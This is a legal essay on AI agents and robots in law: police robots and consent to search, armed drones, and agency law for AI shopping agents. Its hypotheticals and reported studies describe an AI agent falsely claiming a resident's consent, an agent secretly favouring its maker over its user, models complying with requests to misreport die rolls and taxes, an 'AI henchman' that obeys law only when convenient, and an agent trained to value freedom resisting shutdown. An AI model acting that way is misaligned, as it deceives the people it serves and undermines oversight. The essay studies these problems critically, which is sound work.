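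These experiments show that some people will open a door for a robot, and that its apparent job makes a great difference. They do not show how many would let a police robot into their own homes. A student loses very little by holding open the door of a shared building, whereas a householder may have something to hide or may simply dislike the police. Also, none of these robots claimed to be from the police. A person who refuses a police robot knows that officers may come next, and may fear them as much as if they were already at the door.

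Judges deciding whether someone consented voluntarily look for signs of pressure, including several officers crowding a doorway, visible guns and a harsh tone of voice. A polite robot shows none of these, so a court could easily find consent voluntary even if most people would have felt unable to refuse. The robot's recording of the conversation would at least give the judge better evidence than two people's conflicting memories.

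The resident may also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Someone who says "come in" to an officer knows roughly what a person can see from the sitting room, but may not realize that a robot could be carrying a thermal camera and sending live video to a group of detectives. Consent normally extends only as far as a reasonable person would have understood from the conversation, so police ought to describe the equipment before they rely on that consent.

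Police might disguise a robot as a food delivery robot like Booth's to get into a home. Kaminski notes that courts have let police enter homes by deception, for example by pretending to be customers, though officers may not falsely claim to have a warrant. Nothing in those cases clearly rules out such a disguise. The Policing Project at New York University would prevent this by allowing only human operators to converse through a robot and requiring them to begin by giving their names and their agency.

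That rule would also limit the number of requests. An officer can visit only so many houses in a shift, which is one of Surden's accidental constraints. If a program asked instead, police could try every house in a district. Even if only one household in five agreed, police who tried five hundred homes could enter a hundred of them without suspecting anybody.

### When the house opens the door

The resident can use a machine too. Suppose Ana and Ben share a house in which an AI agent runs the doorbell, the front-door lock and a cleaning robot. Ana has told the agent to let in deliveries. While she and Ben are out, two police officers ring the doorbell and ask to look around. The agent tells them they are welcome and unlocks the door.

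*Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990) is the officers' best case. Gail Fischer took police to Edward Rodriguez's apartment, which she called "our" apartment, and opened it with a key. She had moved out weeks earlier and taken the key without his knowledge. The Supreme Court held that the entry would still be lawful if the officers had reasonably believed that she had authority over the apartment. A person has that authority when they share a place and have access to it or control of it for most purposes.

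The agent controls the lock, as Fischer did, but no reasonable officer would think that it lives there. It is more like a hotel clerk, who can open every room but, under *Stoner v. California* (1964), cannot consent to a search of a guest's room. The Court also wrote in *Stoner* that the guest could give up his Fourth Amendment right "either directly or through an agent". If the agent calls Ana and she says yes, it has passed on her consent, and the officers may enter. If she had earlier told it to admit police whenever they asked, the officers could argue that she had consented, though she could not have known then what they would want. An instruction about deliveries does not give police permission to enter.

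Suppose the agent tells the officers that Ana has agreed when she has not, because it misheard her or made it up. *Rodriguez* protects officers who make reasonable mistakes, even when the resident did nothing to cause them. Contract law would protect Ana better, because apparent authority there depends on something the principal did. If courts applied *Rodriguez* generously to household software, residents would lose their privacy whenever it made this mistake. The officers can avoid this by asking to speak to Ana. Under *Rodriguez*, officers are already expected to inquire further when the circumstances are doubtful, and a machine's claim to speak for an absent person should count as doubtful.

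In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), Janet Randolph agreed to let police search the family home for evidence of her husband Scott's cocaine use, but Scott was present and refused. The Court held that the police could not rely on her consent against him. Justice Souter reasoned that no sensible visitor would walk in while one of the occupants was telling them to stay out.

Suppose Ana is at home and invites the officers in, but Ben, watching through the doorbell camera from his office, tells them over its speaker to go away. A sensible visitor would hesitate here too. But in *Fernandez v. California* (2014) the Court required the person objecting to be physically present, and asked sceptically whether someone could object in advance by putting a sign outside the house. Ben's objection therefore probably fails, even if the officers hear him clearly. An agent repeating his standing instruction to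 keep the police out is no better than the sign. If neither resident has consented, the agent does not need to object, because the police still have no permission to come in.

The Court in *Randolph* also observed that an eight-year-old might be able to let police into the part of the house where a salesman could wait, but that nobody would expect the child to authorise a search of the parents' bedroom. A court could similarly give household machines a limited power of consent, allowing them to admit police to the hall but no further.

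Police may be more interested in what the cleaning robot has already recorded than in entering the home. Kaminski thinks Ana's privacy in those recordings could depend on what the robot is compared to. If it is like a friend who turns out to be an informer, Ana took the risk of betrayal when she let it see her home, but if it is like a diary, she keeps her privacy. The diary is the better comparison because a vacuum cleaner, unlike a friend, does not choose to go to the police. The manufacturer may still have a copy of the recordings, and its terms of service may allow it to share them. Kaminski points to a Sixth Circuit case on email in which the court doubted that such terms would usually defeat a customer's privacy, but the Seventh Circuit's decision about Adam Blocker's files shows that courts may not always agree.

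### Force without fear

Edward Garner was fifteen and unarmed when a Memphis police officer shot him in the back of the head as he climbed a fence to flee the scene of a burglary. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not kill a suspect just to prevent an escape. To use deadly force, an officer must have probable cause to believe that the suspect threatens death or serious injury to the officer or others. Courts judge this from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions.

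A robot's operator is often elsewhere and may have plenty of time to decide how to respond. A man who points a gun at the robot threatens only property, unless a bullet could hit someone behind it. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that shooting at a robot hardly justifies force in return. *Garner* as it stands supports this conclusion, because it requires a threat to a person.

In Dallas in July 2016, Micah Johnson was certainly a threat to people, having shot five police officers dead and wounded several others. After negotiations failed, the police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent the robot towards him and detonated the explosive. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) calls this the first deliberate use by American police of a robot armed with deadly force. An officer steered the robot, which could not make decisions.

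Calo told PoliceOne (2016) that he saw little difference between the robot and a police sniper, and that no court would object, because officers need not endanger themselves to deal with an ongoing lethal danger. He is probably right about the courts, but a robot may give the police options that a sniper does not. A robot that can carry a bomb to a man might instead carry gas or a telephone, or keep a camera on him while officers wait.

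American courts do not generally require police to use the least harmful method available, but they might still consider whether police had a robot they did not use. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must look at the whole encounter, not only the moment when the officer felt threatened. The family of someone shot by police could argue that, with a robot ready, police did not need to send in an officer who would then have to shoot. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because the Court left open how far officers should answer for dangers they created themselves.

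On 18 June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County used a drone to disarm a man during a standoff. They had surrounded a house while searching for a wanted parolee reportedly seen with a gun. An indoor drone found him in a corner of the garage with a knife in his hand. According to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*, the deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait. They taped a strong magnet to a drone, and the pilot flew it within inches of him until the magnet pulled the knife away.

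NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) reports that deputies used a drone carrying a magnet to take a knife from a man in a garage. They then sent in a robot dog to clear debris and a real dog to seize him, and he needed treatment for a minor bite. He was in an altered state of consciousness and had not been planning an ambush. If deputies had entered the garage first and he had moved the hand holding the knife, they might well have shot him, and a court might well have found the shooting reasonable. The magnet would probably have failed if he had gripped the knife firmly, but the drone would still have given the deputies time to think.

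Distance can also make force easier to use. Isaacs and colleagues warn that a person may come to seem like a figure on a screen, and that when several people watch and decide together, none of them may feel responsible. They also accept that people may decide better when they are safe and unhurried. In Chula Vista, California, a drone operator checking a report of a man with a gun saw that the man was holding a lighter and told the officers who were on their way.

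The rules on arming these machines are patchy. Federal law prohibits weapons on drones unless the aviation authorities approve them, but it does not cover ground robots. By 2023, Isaacs and colleagues found, only seven states had dealt with weapons on police drones, and there was hardly any law on ground robots. California requires police to get approval and publish a policy before they acquire military-grade equipment, which guarantees a public decision but not a particular outcome. In 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors approved a policy that would have let police kill with robots in extreme cases, then reversed themselves after a public outcry. Los Angeles police policy forbids arming the department's robot dog, according to Criminal Legal News.

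According to Governing, the Policing Project wants a moratorium on robots' use of force, lethal or not, until there is better evidence. The group would let robots touch people only in certain circumstances, such as to protect them during a rescue. A strict reading of this limit might have kept the drone in Sacramento away from the man's hand. A better rule would let a robot take a weapon away if doing so is unlikely to hurt anyone, and would forbid its operator from injuring a person just to protect the robot.

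## When a software agent binds its user

Software can spend a resident's money even though it cannot consent to a police search on the resident's behalf. AI agents compare prices, fill in order forms and pay, as a human assistant would. When an assistant places an order, agency law determines who has to pay for it. Courts developed that law for cases where the buyer, the assistant and the seller were all people, but the assistant is now sometimes a program.

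### What agency law does for each party

American courts take many of their definitions from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under its definition, agency arises only if the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

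Control protects the principal, who can set limits, change the instructions and end the arrangement. An agent has actual authority to do only what they reasonably believe the principal wants. An assistant whose employer asks for ten mugs has no actual authority to buy 1,000.

The seller cannot see those instructions, so the law also recognises apparent authority. If a café owner has paid for a manager's orders for years, the supplier can rely on the next order, even if the owner privately told the manager yesterday to stop. An agent cannot create this authority just by claiming to have it.

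An agent's legal duties protect both the principal and third parties such as sellers. The agent owes the principal obedience, reasonable care and loyalty, and may have to pay for losses caused by ignoring instructions. An agent who claims authority that does not exist must usually compensate the third party. When an order goes wrong, the principal or the seller can therefore seek compensation from the agent, who may have money or insurance and had good reason to be careful.

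A comment in the Restatement explains that a program can be neither a principal nor an agent, because principals and agents must be able to have legal rights and obligations. It calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty instrument.

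### Treating the program's act as the user's

If a program is not a legal agent, its orders have legal effect through attribution, a rule that treats the program's actions as those of a particular person or organisation.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means of acting without a person reviewing each action at the time. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract with each other even if nobody knew of the programs' actions or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one, as when somebody buys from an online shop. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the official comments, includes acts of the person's electronic agents.

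Under the more guarded federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not lose its validity merely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not specify when an action is attributable.

UETA's drafters had simple ordering programs in mind. They reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. But they also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if such programs appeared. The two statutes establish that a contract can be formed without a human acting on either side, but they provide much less guidance on what happens when a program agrees to something its user never wanted.

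In a Canadian case, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

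In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, the airline in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part of it was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

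Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of its information, not that the chatbot had made a contract. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could therefore still try to defend itself. The decision is narrower than the rule it is often cited for, that companies are bound by what their chatbots promise. Small-claims decisions also do not bind other courts.

### Whose knowledge counts

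Attribution is harder when a rule depends on what somebody knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, on which a firm called B2C2 traded using software that ran without human involvement. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update related systems, and the program that fed market prices into the exchange stopped working. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, by buying ether for them at the best available price. That price was B2C2's offer of about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's software sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, then worth more than $3 million.

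Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on the doctrine of mistake, under which a court may refuse to enforce a contract if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental error. But nobody at B2C2 had known about these trades when they happened, so in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. Boonen had set ten bitcoin as a fallback price for when the software lacked market data. The majority asked whether he had foreseen that only a mistaken trader would accept that price and had meant to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not, so Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

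Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a serious error.

The majority's approach made some sense for B2C2's software because it was deterministic. The same inputs always produced the same outputs, so Boonen had in a sense decided in advance what it would do. The people who train a language model do not decide which prices it will accept, and a court will nearly always find that they knew nothing about a particular order. Under the majority's approach, the less a company understood its own software, the more safely it could profit from other people's mistakes. Mance's question avoids this problem because a judge can answer it without determining what anyone was thinking at the time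 of the trade.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The largest dispute so far over who is acting when a person uses an AI agent is about hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets a company sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorization, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. It also carries criminal penalties.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can find and buy products in a customer's Amazon account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In its public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon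 sued in November 2025. According to Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity responded that Amazon did not believe in the customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf".

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's social media accounts, and its users had given it their Facebook passwords. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless let Facebook revoke the company's access, and treated its continued visits after a cease-and-desist letter as unauthorised, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied that reasoning to Comet and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's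 *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

The appeal judges were openly unsure how to describe the arrangement at the June hearing. Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

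On 4 August 2026 the panel overturned the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the hacking statute. Judge Milan Smith began his opinion with the statute's text, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. He interpreted that word to mean a person and called the assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

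This does not settle the case by itself, because either Perplexity or the customer could have been using the tool. The court chose the customer because of how the system works. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back instructions for the browser to carry out. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that the clearest description came from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, which McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) filed for several organisations supporting Perplexity. The panel read "access" as entering a computer system, which Perplexity did not do by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

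*Power Ventures* differed on the same point, because the company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. The court in that case had also mostly discussed permission and assumed that Power Ventures had gained access. Smith's panel added that judges should read unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused. If Amazon were right, customers might be committing a crime by using an AI-assisted browser. The claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the California law defines access more broadly.

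The ruling is a sensible reading of a law against breaking into computers, but a poor general guide to responsibility for AI agents. Perplexity's servers determined what to click, whether or not the click went through the customer's laptop. Some AI agents run in a browser in the maker's data centre but look much the same to the customer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that direct contact between the two companies' servers, or greater control by the maker, could change the result. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or trespass).

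On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). It argued that the ruling left website owners exposed to the "rogue actions" of AI agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The injunction ruling rested on a preliminary record, so new evidence about how the system works could still change the outcome. Amazon had meanwhile blocked Meta's assistant Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates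 Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn lost under the hacking statute against hiQ, a company that copied its public profiles, but later won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Amazon may find a contract claim harder to win, since it has to show that Perplexity either agreed to the conditions itself or wrongly led customers to break them.

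The customers certainly agreed to Amazon's terms, and the Ninth Circuit has held that they are the ones who access Amazon. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks where Perplexity's victory leaves those users legally. A customer who thought of Comet as a hired helper may not have expected to be the one breaking the rules. Amazon is unlikely to sue its own shoppers in large numbers, but it could close their accounts.

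### When the maker is the agent

A company can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday. He says every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday could be one, because Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with software such as a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort candidates without delegating any decision to the company that made it. She also warned that distinguishing software from human decision-makers "would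 potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to people aged forty or older whom the system had screened out since September 2020. That order and the 2024 order were both preliminary. Lin allowed Mobley to try to prove that Workday acted as the employers' agent and that its software discriminated, but did not rule on either point.

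In both cases a company's servers worked out what to do for a customer. The Ninth Circuit asked whose computer had contacted Amazon's, while Lin asked who was doing the work that employers used to do. If a court asked Lin's question about Comet, it might well conclude that customers had handed their shopping over to Perplexity, which is close to Tung's image of the key. The rulings are consistent, because one concerned a criminal statute about entering computers and the other concerned laws that expressly cover agents. But they show that calling software a tool does not settle who should be responsible for it.

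### Ten mugs or a thousand

Suppose Nora, who owns a café, asks an AI agent to buy ten mugs at $12 each. The agent orders 1,000, so the bill is $12,000 instead of $120. The table shows who would bear the loss under each approach, and who would bear it if a human assistant had made the same mistake.

| Approach | A human assistant ordered 1,000 | An AI agent ordered 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority alone | The shop, unless the assistant can pay | The shop |
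| Apparent authority | Nora, unless the assistant can pay | Nora, unless the maker has to pay |
| A mistake the shop should have noticed | The shop | The shop |
| The tool view | Does not apply | Nora, unless the maker has to pay |

Nora authorised only ten mugs, so if actual authority were the only basis for binding her, the shop could not hold her to 1,000. It could sue a human assistant who had wrongly claimed to speak for her, but suing a program would be pointless.

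Apparent authority depends on what Nora led the shop to believe. If she connected the agent to her account and has always paid for its orders, the shop can reasonably treat the next one as hers. That is less reasonable if the order is a hundred times larger than usual, unless the shop is a wholesaler that gets such orders every day. Nora might also become bound by what she does after the purchase. If she starts selling the spare mugs, she has approved the purchase (lawyers call this ratification) and must pay for all of them.

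Under the tool view, the order is Nora's, as if she had typed it, so the question of the agent's authority doesn't arise. She bears the loss from the agent's malfunction. She could try to recover it from the maker, but the terms of service for such products commonly exclude or limit the maker's liability.

Nora's best argument for getting out of the contract is mistake. American courts may release a buyer from a contract based on a one-sided mistake if the mistake concerned something basic, the buyer did not bear the risk of it, and the seller had reason to know of it. A clerk who saw an order for 1,000 mugs from a six-table café would have reason to ask whether it was a mistake. But if the shop's software accepted the order, the *Quoine* majority would look at what the shop's programmer knew, and the programmer has never heard of Nora. Mance would ask what a reasonable shopkeeper would have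 made of the order, which gives her a much better chance.

Section 10 of UETA may not help Nora. It lets an individual cancel an order after making an error in dealing with a seller's program, if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the buyer reports it promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. If Nora had typed two extra zeros herself on a site without a confirmation page, she could probably cancel. Here the agent made the error, and if there was a confirmation page, the agent clicked through that too. Nora may therefore find it harder to cancel an order because of her agent's error than because of her own. She could reply that if the agent's order counts as her act, its error should count as hers as well. That seems right, but if there was a confirmation page, she still had a chance to correct the error and could not cancel under this rule.

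The sum at stake is usually less than $12,000. If Nora cancels before the shop sends the mugs, the shop can sell them to other customers and claim only its expenses and perhaps some lost profit from her.

### Should an AI agent count as a legal agent?

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that agency law would be fairer to users than the tool view. Nora cannot inspect the program or predict its stranger failures, yet under the tool view she is responsible for all of them. Under agency law she would be responsible only for what she had authorised or had led the shop to expect. The shop would then have a reason to query an odd order, which takes one email. Agency law also fits how people use these products, since they set a goal and leave the choices to the software, as they would with an assistant. According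 to Rijo, Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described Comet's assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

The reply is that agency law is fair to outsiders partly because the agent can pay. Software can't pay, so a rule that releases Nora moves the loss to the shop, which had even less control over the software than she did. Air Canada's argument shows how a company might use the idea to send a customer with a complaint to sue a chatbot. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who described the substitution effect, argued in a 2024 article that using an AI program in place of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

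Users could also exploit the rule. Suppose Nora tells a software agent to buy ten shares and it buys 1,000. She can ratify the purchase and keep the profit if the share price rises, or call the purchase unauthorised if the price falls. Principals have always had some of this freedom, but the seller of the shares could at least sue a human agent.

Legislators can give Nora most of the protection she needs without making the program an agent. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* that attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. An optional article stops the other party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The shop could hold Nora to an order for twelve mugs, but probably not to an order for 1,000 that any shopkeeper would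 have questioned. This works much like apparent authority, but Nora remains the only buyer, and neither she nor the shop can blame the software as a separate party. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

When the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake, the loss still has to be allocated between Nora and the maker. *Mobley* suggests treating the maker as the legal agent, since a company can hold money, owe duties and take out insurance. Makers will object that they sell software and never agreed to act for each customer, and their terms will probably say so. But under the Restatement, the label in a contract does not decide whether somebody is an agent. A court would look at what the company undertook to do, and a company that advertises an assistant to do people's shopping has undertaken a substantial task for them.

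## Loyalty, personal liability and the power to refuse

Attributing the program's order to Nora determines who pays for the thousand mugs after the order has gone wrong, but it does not replace the protection a human assistant would have given her and other people beforehand. Assistants owe duties to the person they work for, can lose money or a job over a bad mistake, and can refuse an instruction that would harm somebody else.

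### What a human agent owes

A legal agent owes the principal a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which means acting only for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. In Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent who sets out to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000 may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. Because the duty is so broad, the principal doesn't have to list every possible trick in advance. Agents must also tell the principal about important facts. An agent who spends $150 on a delivery when the limit was $100 owes the principal $50.

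Agents only have to obey lawful instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a promise to do something unlawful is unenforceable, and that an agent who does it is personally liable even if the principal gave the order. Suppose Nora told an assistant to post reviews falsely accusing a rival café of poisoning its customers. The assistant could refuse, and an assistant who posted them could be sued along with Nora.

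Officials have long faced the same risk. Captain George Little of the US Navy seized a ship sailing from a French port, as President John Adams's orders allowed. Congress had authorised seizing only ships sailing to French ports, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held that Little had to pay damages. Officials who break the law still risk lawsuits, prosecution and dismissal. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants may refuse them, though O'Keefe and colleagues say the extent of civil servants' right to refuse is unclear. Damages are less of a threat now, because courts give many officials immunity and employers usually pay when officials lose.

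### Threats that do not work on software

These duties constrain people because anyone who breaks them has something to lose. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) examines the incentives, monitoring and enforcement that principals use to control human agents, and argues that none of them works the same way on software.

A sales agent on commission earns more when the principal does, but a program has no use for a commission. Developers could perhaps train a program to care about its own money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Incentives may also address the wrong fault. Human agents often do harm by putting themselves first, while AI agents often do it by failing at an unfamiliar task, as the program that ordered a thousand mugs did.

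Monitoring is difficult because software can act faster and in greater volume than a person can follow, and a user who checked every step would lose the time the software was supposed to save. An AI agent may also delegate parts of a task to other AI agents, whereas a human agent generally needs the principal's consent to delegate. Companies can use other AI systems as monitors, but those can fail in the same ways. A human agent must tell the principal what the agent knows or should know, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows".

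Still, software could be easier to monitor than people, because a program can record every action it takes, including those an employee would probably leave unrecorded, such as accepting a bribe. Kolt supports proposals for such logs, along with labels that identify AI agents to the people they deal with. The records need careful reading, since a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached a decision.

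Enforcement weakens most when a program replaces a human agent. A principal can dismiss human agents, a court can fine them, and neighbours and colleagues can shun them. Switching off a program does not punish it, and may hurt the user more than the program if a business depends on it. Training a program to value its freedom would give it something to fear, but also a reason to resist shutdown.

### Whose side the software is on

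Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an AI agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user got what they asked for within their budget, so has no reason to suspect anything. A log would help only if somebody looked for the cheaper offer.

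AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that these aims, as companies now understand them, do not cover loyalty to the user or disclosure to third parties. A seller needs to know whom an agent represents to decide whether to deal with that person and whom to pursue if something goes wrong. Amazon complained of a similar problem when Perplexity would not label its shopping assistant.

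*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that programmers cannot simply copy a human agent's duties into software. Agency law generally assumes one principal, or several who have all agreed to share an agent. A model, however, follows rules from the company that trained it, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user. When these conflict, the developer's instructions typically override the user's. A model with undivided loyalty to its user would have to ignore safety rules and help with crimes. The paper concludes that only the company providing the service could plausibly be the legal agent, and adds that holding the company liable would not by itself make the model loyal.

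This is a good objection to calling a program loyal, but a weaker one to imposing a duty of loyalty on its maker. Lawyers also serve several clients and follow rules that no client can waive. They are disloyal if they take a secret payment from the other side, but not if they refuse to forge a document for a client. A court could likewise forbid hidden deals with sellers without requiring the software to do whatever the user wants. Makers would probably try to avoid the duty through their terms of service, so legislators might have to make it mandatory.

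Kolt also thinks loyalty to a single user is too narrow, because an AI agent can serve its user well while harming others. Kolt wants AI agents to promote a wider range of interests but doesn't specify whose. This is a serious gap, because the more interests an agent is supposed to balance, the easier it is for its maker to add the maker's own without anyone noticing.

### Asking people and programs to cheat

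A program with nothing to lose might also be more likely than a person to do wrong when asked. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments that tested this. In the basic task, people watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each spot they reported, so they could make more by lying.

About 95 percent of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. Others left the reporting to a simple program. When they had to write a rule for each number, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. That share fell to about half when they chose a set of examples for the program to learn from, and to about 15 percent when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating, so the last figure may understate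 honesty, but people were clearly more willing to cheat when they did not have to give explicit instructions to do so.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions. The instruction writers asked people and machines to cheat about equally often. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, while about half of the human agents refused.

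In a second task, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 percent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat fully.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings, either in the developer's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. A general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" made GPT-4 mostly refuse to cheat in the die task. The other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the user's message ended with a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. This is a problem for developers, who cannot foresee every kind of cheating and write a ban for each.

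All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and AI companies have since replaced them several times, so these compliance rates may not describe current models. Later models may not refuse more often, since the oldest of the four was the easiest to restrain. The human figures should stay accurate for longer, but they come from anonymous online workers with a few cents at stake. An employee who could lose a job by refusing might well comply more often.

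### Software built to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, to refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. This requirement would substitute for the human agent's power to refuse. The AI agents would have legal duties but not rights or legal personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to company law, which allows people to form companies only for lawful purposes and lets courts dissolve those that repeatedly commit crimes.

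They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that follows the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. They liken it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A henchman would be less likely than a human accomplice to testify against its boss in return for a lighter sentence, and the boss might be able to erase its memory. Customers may want such software. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Unless the law requires it, makers therefore have little commercial reason to build software that refuses illegal orders.

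But somebody has to decide what is illegal. Suppose a police department's AI agent receives a file that Google's software has matched to a known abuse image. Federal courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open it, and where no court has ruled, a careful lawyer could defend either answer. O'Keefe and colleagues would prioritise the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They leave open which other laws an agent should follow, how it should resolve doubts and how much legal risk it may take. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without claiming a consensus.

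In practice, whoever trains and configures the agent would decide which orders it refuses. If that is a company, its lawyers could block a lawful policy of an elected government. If it is the government, officials who want to do something illegal could supply a legal opinion saying that it is allowed. A human subordinate could still refuse, but an agent configured to accept official opinions could not.

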